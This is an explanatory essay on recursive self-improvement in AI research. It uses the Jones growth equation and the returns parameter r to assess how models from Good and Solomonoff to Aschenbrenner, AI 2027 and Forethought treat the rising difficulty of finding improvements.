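# Diminishing returns to AI research and the critique of recursive self-improvement models

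## The self-improvement argument and its unstated premise

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI contributes to the research that produces its more capable successors. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI, and that machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. Critics, many of them economists, accept that this feedback loop exists. They object that many models of it omit or underestimate how quickly improvements become harder to find, and that research needs things besides thinking, such as computers to run experiments on. If they are right, AI could take over all AI research and progress might still slow down after a burst.

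As of late 2026, AI already does a growing share of AI research, including writing code for new AI systems, running experiments and sometimes finding better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that AI contributes meaningfully to AI progress and that the contribution has been growing. They also criticize inconsistent use of the term "recursive self-improvement", which some people apply to any technology that helps to improve itself and others only to full automation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, covering cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether progress then explodes, runs faster by some fixed multiple or fizzles out. The broad sense is more useful because it doesn't assume an answer to the disputed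 question of which outcome will follow.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was put together, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. "Explosive" progress in science would follow, which a note defines as progress far faster than in any science before. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

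The version that everyone quotes came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and therefore better than itself, if humans designed it.
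4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The fourth step does not appear in the famous passage. Ord calls it implicit, though Good comes close to stating it in his abstract, where he writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines.

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements could become smaller and take longer. If the first machine needs a year to design a successor that is 10 percent better, and the successor needs five years to find another 1 percent, steps 1 to 4 all hold without an intelligence explosion.

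Good did consider one way for the explosion to fail, a ceiling on machine intelligence, and in 1962 called it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. But improvements could also become harder to make long before machines reached any ceiling. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay comes closer to this concern, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway.

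### The missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010), which restates Good's argument as a formal induction. He found that its most crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the whole question as one about the returns on reinvested cognition.

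Good's argument needs the premise that each round of improvement increases the AI's research ability more than it increases the difficulty of the next round. Suppose every round makes the AI 20 percent faster at research. If each improvement of that size takes 30 percent more work than the last, each round lasts about 8 percent longer than the one before, even though the AI keeps improving. After ten rounds, the next takes more than twice as long as the first. If each improvement takes only 10 percent more work, rounds get about 8 percent shorter, and after ten rounds the next takes less than half as long as the first.

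The table below illustrates the same point with rounds of equal length and gains of varying size, starting from a capability of 100. The fading column uses Chalmers's numbers, and the other two are invented to match.

| Round | Fading loop: gain, new level | Steady loop: gain, new level | Accelerating loop: gain, new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 110 | 10%, 110 | 10%, 110 |
| 2 | 5%, 116 | 10%, 121 | 20%, 132 |
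| 3 | 2.5%, 118 | 10%, 133 | 40%, 185 |
| 4 | 1.25%, 120 | 10%, 146 | 80%, 333 |
| 5 | 0.625%, 121 | 10%, 161 | 160%, 865 |

Round 1 is the same in every column, so after one round an observer cannot know which loop they are in. The fading loop never reaches 122, however long it runs. If the gains still shrank, but more slowly, as 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on (10 divided by the round number), capability would rise without limit, but it would take more than 600 rounds to double.

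Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the premise doesn't have to hold forever. Chalmers notes that a limited number of rounds, say a hundred, is enough if the gains add up to superintelligence. So the argument can succeed even though returns must diminish eventually. The outcome depends on whether they diminish near the level where AI takes over the research or only after AI has become far more capable.

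### Automation, speed-up, acceleration and singularity

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running four claims together.

Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI, on its own and at equal cost, can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A company might reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. The definition concerns who can do the research and does not specify how fast it would progress.

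Automating AI research would probably bring a one-time speed-up. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as much effective research effort, it would make progress faster. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, allows for an initial speed-up when AI takes over the work, followed by a slowdown if the feedback from AI progress to further progress is too weak.

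In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labor and computing hardware stay fixed. That condition matters because AI companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people every year, and this added spending may be what speeds up progress. When improvements in software alone drive the acceleration, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Forethought also describes slower loops through hardware, in which AI designs better chips or, with robots, builds more of them. It estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Bringing new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Even if the software loop is weak, the hardware loops could still produce a slower explosion.

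A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example above where each round is about 8 percent shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into twelve years if the first lasts a year. That cannot happen if rounds have some minimum length, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the length of a round arbitrarily close to zero. With rounds of fixed length, growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. In Ord's example, capability grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after.

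Writers define the key terms differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's recursive process, whether or not it goes to infinity, while the novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), treats the existence of minds greater than human as its essential feature. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since every such model must stop fitting the world at some point. An argument against a literal infinity is therefore a poor argument against fast takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a very few years. Equally, evidence that AI will soon automate AI research is not by itself evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

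### Why speed matters for risk

People who worry about catastrophe from AI care about these distinctions because safety work takes time. Developers have to test a model, find its failures and fix them, and governments and other institutions have to understand what has changed before they can respond. Cunningham and colleagues expect sudden increases in capability to leave less time for technical and social safeguards. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and that faster progress would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. AI could also speed up safety research, but Ord expects it to speed up the processes that create risk even more.

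The problem extends beyond the laboratories. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress compressed into a few years, when societies would face one consequential, hard-to-reverse decision after another, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction.

A burst of AI progress could be dangerous without leading to a singularity, or even sustaining itself. A tenfold speed-up that lasted only one year would still produce ten years of progress in that year. The critique of self-improvement models bears on how long such a burst could last and how far it could go, but it cannot by itself show that no burst will come.

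### What AI research runs on

Whether difficulty grows faster than ability depends partly on the inputs to research. Human researchers choose questions, design experiments and judge results, and AI systems do a growing share of this work. Research also requires data to train the models, ranging from internet text to tasks written specifically for training.

Computing power, or compute, has three uses. Training compute goes into the final training of a model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly by training models that are never released. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs and about 90 percent to experiments. Critics doubt that extra thinking alone would speed up research much,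 because even a million AI researchers would have to share the computers that run experiments.

One product of research using these inputs is software efficiency, which is how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing yields. When efficiency doubles, the same result takes half the computing. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the computing needed to match the basic text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency.

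### Two measures of capability

Efficiency is not the same as capability, and capability is harder to put a number on. Two measures dominate the discussion.

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's overview) into one number. Models score higher by doing well on harder benchmarks, and a statistical fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, so scores can be compared by their differences but not their ratios. Companies can inflate their scores by tuning models to popular benchmarks.

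The other measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fit a curve to the AI's success rate against task length, and find where the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The figure does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours.

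METR considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

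Whether AI progress accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it, which bears directly on the table of rounds. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 10 points a year is linear growth on the ECI but a yearly quadrupling of the time horizon. A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, treats the two graphs as essentially the same graph with a transformed axis. Software efficiency partly avoids this problem because halving the computing needed for the same result is a physical fact, which is one reason modelers like it. But as Ord points out, a model of exploding efficiency is not yet a model of exploding intelligence. Even with unlimited computing, current methods might remain weak at tasks whose output nobody has a clean way to grade.

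### Elasticity

Economists compare the strength of different inputs by their elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose a laboratory hires 1 percent more researchers, buys no new computers, and finds improvements 0.4 percent faster. The elasticity of its progress with respect to researchers is 0.4. If that figure held over larger changes, doubling the staff would speed up progress by only about a third, because more researchers would be sharing the same computers.

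Cunningham and colleagues use the concept to turn Good's missing premise into something measurable in principle. They consider a 1 percent rise in software efficiency, with human labor and physical computing held fixed. Better AI speeds up the research, while the loss of the easiest ideas slows it down. If the amount of efficiency gained per month rises by more than 1 percent, the growth rate climbs and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 percent, growth stays exponential. At anything less, the growth rate falls and the self-improvement loop fades, even though each new AI is a better researcher than the last.

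## How growing difficulty enters a model of research

Most recent models of self-improvement take their central equation from the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to correct earlier theories in which, as he recounts in *Growth* (1998), each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of knowledge every year. Under those theories, an economy with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast, and a growing population makes growth speed up. But in the twentieth century, the number of researchers in the United States rose greatly while productivity growth stayed flat or fell. In Jones's equation, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

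### The Jones equation

Ord writes the equation like this:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency.
- dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time.
- L is research labor, the number of researchers at work at that moment. In this simplest version, labor is the only kind of research effort.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
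- λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 41 percent faster, because they chase the same ideas and spend time coordinating, and doubling the speed takes four times as many people.
- β (beta) is increasing difficulty, or "fishing out". The higher it is, the more past progress has used up the easy improvements.

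The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out of the right side, and the same researchers produce the same percentage gain every year forever, as in the older theory. If β is positive, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, which means halving it when β = 1.

Whether past discoveries help or hinder researchers depends on how one counts. When β is between 0 and 1, researchers who inherit a better technology add more to it each year in absolute terms than their predecessors did, but less in percentage terms. When β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole and about 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips, taking λ as 1. So difficulty can rise very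 quickly in one field and slowly in another. (Some of Jones's papers use φ, which equals 1 − β. A reader who meets φ = −2 is looking at β = 3.)

### Why a fixed workforce slows down

Suppose the number of researchers stays constant and β is positive. As A rises, its growth rate falls, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. At β = 1, if the first doubling takes a year, the next three take two, four and eight years. Technology still improves by the same absolute amount every year, for example from 100 to 200 to 300 to 400, but each step is a smaller share of the existing level.

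In this equation, improvements get harder to find but never run out. With a fixed workforce, A grows ever more slowly but eventually passes any given level. It approaches a limit only if the workforce shrinks. Jones shows that when the number of researchers falls at a constant percentage rate, knowledge levels off at a finite value. Ord points out that endless slow growth is a by-product of the simple power law, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling.

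Steady growth in A requires a growing workforce. If L grows at n percent a year, A's growth settles at λn/β percent a year, the rate at which the extra labor exactly offsets the extra difficulty. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe r in *Estimating Idea Production* as the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input once both are growing steadily. If research effort doubles every ten years and r is 0.5, technology doubles every twenty years. In steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort does, so r is also the number of doublings of A per doubling of cumulative effort.

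Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that each doubling of total past research yields the same number of doublings in software efficiency, and it gives a theoretical and an empirical reason. In theory, researchers find the easier ideas first, and a typical idea improves software by some proportion, such as a factor of two, instead of by a fixed amount. If the difficulty of problems varies over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort should then produce roughly as many new ideas as the last. The empirical support comes mostly from other technologies. The cost of solar panels and transistors, for instance, fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of the number ever made, over several decades. Those curves track production more than research, and Forethought concedes that this assumption is one of the likelier sources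 of an error that would overturn the whole analysis.

The form of the equation also limits what A can represent. Erdil and colleagues consider the equation suitable only where exponential growth in research effort should eventually produce exponential growth in the output. A benchmark index that rises by the same number of points each year while research effort grows exponentially does not meet this condition unless the modeler transforms it, for example by treating every fixed number of points as a doubling. Any estimate of β therefore depends on the choice of scale discussed above.

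### Letting AI supply the labor

In an ordinary industry, better technology does not create more researchers, or does so only slowly as a richer economy supports more people. AI is different because the technology can do the research.

The simplest way to put this into the equation is to suppose that AI does all the research and to write L = C·A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If C stays fixed and software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting C·A for L gives

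dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Software efficiency now affects its own growth rate in two ways. The larger workforce raises the rate by a factor of A^λ, and the greater difficulty lowers it by a factor of A^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates on fixed hardware with no human help. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. If the two are equal, so that r = 1, growth stays exponential.

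This restates the elasticity condition with a symbol for each part. A 1 percent rise in efficiency changes the amount of progress per month by 1 + λ − β percent, which exceeds 1 percent exactly when λ exceeds β. Cunningham and colleagues split the total the same way, into a direct effect of existing technology on research (here 1 − β) and an indirect effect through more capable AI (here λ). They allow either number to change, so in their version a loop can accelerate for a while and then fade.

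The equation L = C·A is a great simplification. It leaves out human researchers and does not separately account for the computing that experiments need. It also treats every gain in efficiency as an equal gain in research labor, although many measurements of efficiency concern the computing needed to train a model, while the size of the workforce depends on the computing needed to run one. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound because it also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could make their successors smarter as well as more efficient. But leaving out the computing needed for experiments tends to make the model overestimate progress, so it is hard to call it a lower bound on the whole process.

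AI may not have to do all the research for growth to explode. Jones models a whole economy in which machines do a share α of research tasks and the stock of machines grows along with output. Knowledge then grows at n/(β − α), where n is the growth rate of the population. As α rises toward β, the growth rate rises without limit, and once α reaches β no steady growth path exists. If β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research tasks would be enough. The same reasoning applied to software on fixed hardware gives a threshold of 1/r, so with r = 1.25 AI would have to do more than 80 percent of the tasks. Both results assume that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. Jones also notes that history poses a problem, because microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have been automating parts of research for a century or more and American growth has not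 sped up, although it might have slowed without them.

### Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion

In the equation above, any positive β means diminishing returns, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. Showing that ideas get harder to find therefore would not refute an intelligence explosion in this model, although people on both sides sometimes argue as if it would.

In a toy example from Forethought, each doubling of software efficiency takes one and a half times as much research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so the doublings get faster, taking 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, the doublings would get slower.

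Both the critic and the defender of an explosion therefore need a claim about how large β is. If β is zero, the growth rate rises with A for any positive λ, however severe the duplication, so a model that leaves out β assumes its conclusion that growth accelerates.

The Jones equation gives the same kind of result with smooth growth. In this example, λ = 1, so there is no duplication penalty, and the first doubling takes one month.

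With β = 1.25, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before. The fifth doubling takes two months and the ninth takes four. The first ten doublings take roughly two years and multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

With β = 0.8, r is 1.25. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. The first ten doublings take less than six months, and the infinitely many that remain fit into the next two months. The whole process takes about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. No real development cycle could shrink to nothing, so the second case is, at best, realistic for only part of the process.

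After three doublings the two cases are only about a month apart, at 3.6 and 2.6 months. The difference in r between them is also small compared with the uncertainty in r. Forethought's own rough guess for r, with hardware held constant, ranges from 0.5 to 2.

The meaning of r varies in the literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so the test for acceleration looks the same, but they differ elsewhere. The table shows both, with the first doubling taking one unit of time.

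| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's r = 1 + λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 1.09 times as long | 15.2 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.7 |
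| 1 | 0 | infinite | 2 | 0.5 times as long | 2.0 | 2 |

The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. For the same ratio, a lower λ makes both the acceleration and the fading gentler, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β. Ord's exponent therefore gives information that r alone does not.

### A fading loop can still be fast

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as AI improves, but it may fall from a very high level. Progress can therefore be large even in this case, which is usually called a "fizzle". In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software is about 30 times as efficient after a little under a year.

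How far could a fading loop go before progress was back to its old pace? Suppose automation multiplies research effort by S overnight. The growth rate of efficiency jumps by a factor of S^λ. From then on it changes in proportion to A^(λ−β), which falls if r is below 1. Let G be the factor by which efficiency has grown since automation. The old pace returns when the jump and the decline cancel out:

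S^λ × G^(λ−β) = 1, so G = S^(λ/(β−λ)) = S^(r/(1−r))

With S = 30 and r = 0.5, the exponent is 1, and efficiency grows 30-fold before the loop fades and progress returns to its old pace. With r = 0.8, the exponent is 4, and efficiency grows about 810,000-fold before the same happens.

Turning these factors into dates also requires assuming that λ is 0.5 and that efficiency tripled every year before automation. That rate is close to the doubling every eight months that Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. Under these assumptions, a 30-fold increase in effort makes progress about 5.5 times as fast at first. The results illustrate the equation and are not forecasts. They ignore any ceiling on efficiency, the need for computing to run experiments, the time needed to train each model, and the likelihood that automation would arrive gradually.

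| r | Growth in efficiency before the old pace returns | Time until then | Growth in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30-fold | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| 0.7 | 2,800-fold | 3.5 years | 48-fold |
| 0.8 | 810,000-fold | 6 years | 89-fold |
| 0.9 | 20 trillion-fold | 13 years | 180-fold |
| 1.25 | the old pace never returns | no limit | 10,000-fold |

At r = 0.8, the six years contain about 20 doublings, compared with 9 or 10 at the old pace. Someone skeptical of fast takeoff can reasonably say that 810,000-fold growth sounds more dramatic than it is, since it is roughly twice the usual number of doublings. But much of the excess comes early. Growth in the first year alone is 89-fold, which would have taken about four years before automation. The return to a normal pace after six years does little to help institutions that have to react within that first year.

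The final size of a fading burst changes by a factor of more than 600 billion between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. I put no weight on the larger figures, since some limit would surely stop the growth long before efficiency had increased 20 trillion-fold. Growth in the first year changes only about 11-fold over the same range, because difficulty has had less time to build up.

The duplication penalty matters more in the short run. If λ were 1 instead of 0.5, with r still at 0.8, the 30-fold increase in effort would make progress 30 times as fast at first. Efficiency would then grow about 7,300-fold in the first year instead of 89-fold, and progress would return to its old pace after three and a half years. The burst is the same size in both cases, because S^(r/(1−r)) does not depend on λ, but the world has much less time to adjust when λ is 1.

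The size of S is just as uncertain. Forethought expects that a company able to train the first fully capable AI researcher could soon run millions of copies, which would make 30 a conservative estimate. But the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and S would start small and grow as running costs fell. Forethought roughly estimates an early pace of one doubling every month or two. The example with λ = 0.5 starts within that range, with a doubling about every six weeks.

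Conversely, an acceleration can sustain itself and still be slow. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.95, so that r is about 1.05, and suppose automation brings no initial jump because the AI researchers at first only replace the human ones. Efficiency starts out tripling every year, as before. The equation now leads to a singularity, but only after about 18 years. The first ten doublings take 5.3 years, compared with 6.3 at the old pace, a difference that would be hard to notice at the time.

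Whether the loop fades and whether takeoff is fast are therefore separate questions. Evidence that r is below 1 counts against a software intelligence explosion. To rule out a fast takeoff, a critic would also have to show that automation adds little effective effort at first, that duplication wastes most of the added effort, or that some other limit ends the burst early.

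## The critique premise by premise, and the models it applies to

The critique of self-improvement models comes down to a short argument:

1. Influential models of recursive self-improvement leave out increasing difficulty or set it too low.
2. AI research gets harder as it advances.
3. It gets harder faster than better AI can make up for.
4. So these models give no good reason to expect a fast takeoff.

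Premise 1 is about what forecasters wrote, so anyone can check it by reading their work, whereas premises 2 and 3 are about the world. Almost everyone in the debate accepts premise 2, but it does little to resolve the debate because an explosion is compatible with diminishing returns. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which amounts to the claim that r is below 1.

The critique's conclusion is weaker than it may sound. A forecast can come true even if the model behind it was bad, and self-improvement with diminishing returns can still be fast at first.

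### A model without increasing difficulty

Premise 1 fits an early mathematical model very well. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, started from the observation that the price of computing halved about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, the research community would be twice as large, so the price would halve in two years instead. In his equations, c is the size of the research community (the human community counts as 1), x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI researchers and k is a constant:

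dc/dt = R x

(dx/dt)/x = k c

In the first equation, money buys AI researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, each researcher raises x by the same percentage every year, however advanced the technology already is. Jones removed this assumption from growth theory ten years later. Under it, any positive spending makes the research community infinite in a finite time, which is about 11 years if the initial budget buys a tenth of the human community's capacity each year.

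Multiplying the right side of the second equation by x^(−β) adds the missing term. With Solomonoff's starting values and Jones's β of 0.2 for transistor density, the model reaches infinity in 14 to 15 years instead of 11. With Jones's β of 3 for the whole American economy, it never reaches infinity. The threshold is β = 1, as in the software model when λ is 1. So Solomonoff did assume his conclusion, but for a technology that behaved like computer chips, correcting the mistake would only have delayed the explosion.

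Solomonoff called the continued fall in computing costs the critical part of his equations and recognized that it was also the weak point. He noted that the fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

Leaving a factor out of a model is different from claiming that it is zero. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in defense of his model of an economy of copied human minds, which Yudkowsky had criticized for ignoring the gains from faster and better-designed minds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky accepted the general point but replied that this omission predictably biased the result toward slower growth. By the same standard, a model that omits β is biased toward faster growth.

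### Increasing difficulty in prose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, discussed diminishing returns in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from his online debate with Hanson. He used the example of two bond investors. The total income of one who spends the interest grows linearly, while that of one who buys more bonds with it grows exponentially. He argued that when an AI's own ability drives its improvement, the process should either peter out or accelerate explosively, which he called going "FOOM". He thought it unlikely that returns would diminish in exactly the way needed to keep growth at a pace humans could follow.

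In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the equation for reinvested interest has no keyhole, because any interest rate gives smooth growth. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting longer than six months while disclaiming quantitative predictions. He answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit Earth.

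That answer works only if the gap is small, and the Jones equation suggests it isn't. In the examples above, a loop with r = 0.9 took 13 years to fade, and one with r = 1.05 and no initial jump took 18 years to reach its singularity. Estimates of r are uncertain enough that values this close to 1 are a real possibility. But the loop with r = 0.9 also multiplied efficiency 180-fold in its first year, so progress need not be gradual even when r is near 1. Forethought adds that people might deliberately hold progress near the line, slowing it when it frightens them and easing the limits when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID restrictions.

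Refuting the keyhole argument would also leave part of the case in *Hard Takeoff* intact. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect a sudden jump, but not the only one. He took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding the last component makes a mind far more powerful.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was writing about a "difficulty curve", though still without an equation for it. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while human researchers do the work. If the researchers ran on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the next would take 9, then 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky calls this calculation naive and doesn't believe its numbers. The true path would depend on how much harder each generation of chips is to design than the last, which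 nobody observes directly. But he thinks that if difficulty followed a regular curve steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved the exponential progress in computing that they did.

As stated, that is wrong. It holds for a workforce of fixed size, but the number of chip researchers grew. With λ = 1 and β = 2, a workforce growing at 40 percent a year would improve its technology by 20 percent a year indefinitely, yet progress in the same technology would fizzle if AI took over the research on fixed hardware. The argument needs evidence that chips improved faster than research effort grew. Yudkowsky supplies it elsewhere in the report, noting that computing power doubled more often than Intel's investment did and citing the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

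Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses this in more detail in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that AI companies could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers soon after automating AI research, about a million times the research effort of a leading laboratory. This would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less. A decade in a year is only a tenfold speed-up from a million times the effort, so he already allows a lot for waste and scarce computing power.

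Aschenbrenner answers two objections about difficulty. One is that the extra researchers would only maintain the current pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find. He calls this a "knife-edge assumption", since the added effort would have to match the added difficulty almost exactly. He guesses that a laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold in four years. At that rate, a million-fold increase is 24 years of staff growth at once, so he seems right that progress would speed up.

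The other objection is that progress would jump and then fizzle. He offers what he calls napkin math. Efficiency rose about 100-fold in four years while research effort rose about tenfold. If AI does the research, a 100-fold gain in efficiency supplies 100 times as much effort, and the next 100-fold gain requires only ten times as much. That corresponds to r = 2. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes all the progress to research staff, although computing power for experiments was also growing.

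But Aschenbrenner also argues that the initial boost would be large enough to produce a lot of progress even if the feedback loop faded. The Jones equation supports this. If computing stays fixed and λ is one-sixth, a million times the effort gives ten times the pace. The table shows how long a decade's worth of progress would then take, and how long it would take if the same effort only tripled the pace at first.

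| r | Pace starts ten times as fast | Pace starts three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 5.5 years |

If r is as low as 0.5, Aschenbrenner's estimate would therefore rise from one year to three, which most people would still consider a fast takeoff. The initial tenfold speed-up matters about as much as r, and Aschenbrenner argues for it mostly by saying that AI researchers would waste fewer experiments.

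### Models that include increasing difficulty

In their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, such as from an AI that matches the best human programmers to one that matches the best AI researchers. They then divide those times by the speed-up they expect from AI at each stage. The forecast includes increasing difficulty only through the estimates of human research time, so a reader who thinks research will get harder than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect has to dispute the estimate for each gap instead of changing a single number.

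Its successor, the AI Futures Model, which the same group released at the end of 2025, has a separate parameter for the difficulty of finding ideas. In that model, AI can trigger an explosion if its "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, improves quickly enough to outweigh the rise in that difficulty.

Tom Davidson had already made difficulty central to a model in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He expressed it through r and treated an r below 1 as a serious possibility. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80 percent range from under one year to more than twelve. He put the probability of a software-driven singularity at roughly 65 percent and guessed that it would stop after a 100-fold to 1,000-fold gain.

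Daniel Eth and Davidson built the 2025 Forethought analysis around the same parameter. A later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, puts the chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60 percent, which leaves about 40 percent for the critics' side of premise 3.

| Work | Where increasing difficulty appears | What remains of premise 1 |
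|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Absent from the equations, with a caveat in prose | It holds |
| *Hard Takeoff*, 2008 | Prose only | No value to check |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Prose, as an unmeasured "difficulty curve" | No value to check |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Prose and rough arithmetic implying r = 2 | A dispute about the value |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, 2025 | Inside estimates of human research time | A dispute about those estimates |
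| Davidson, 2023; Forethought, 2025; AI Futures Model, 2025 | Its own parameter | A dispute about the value |

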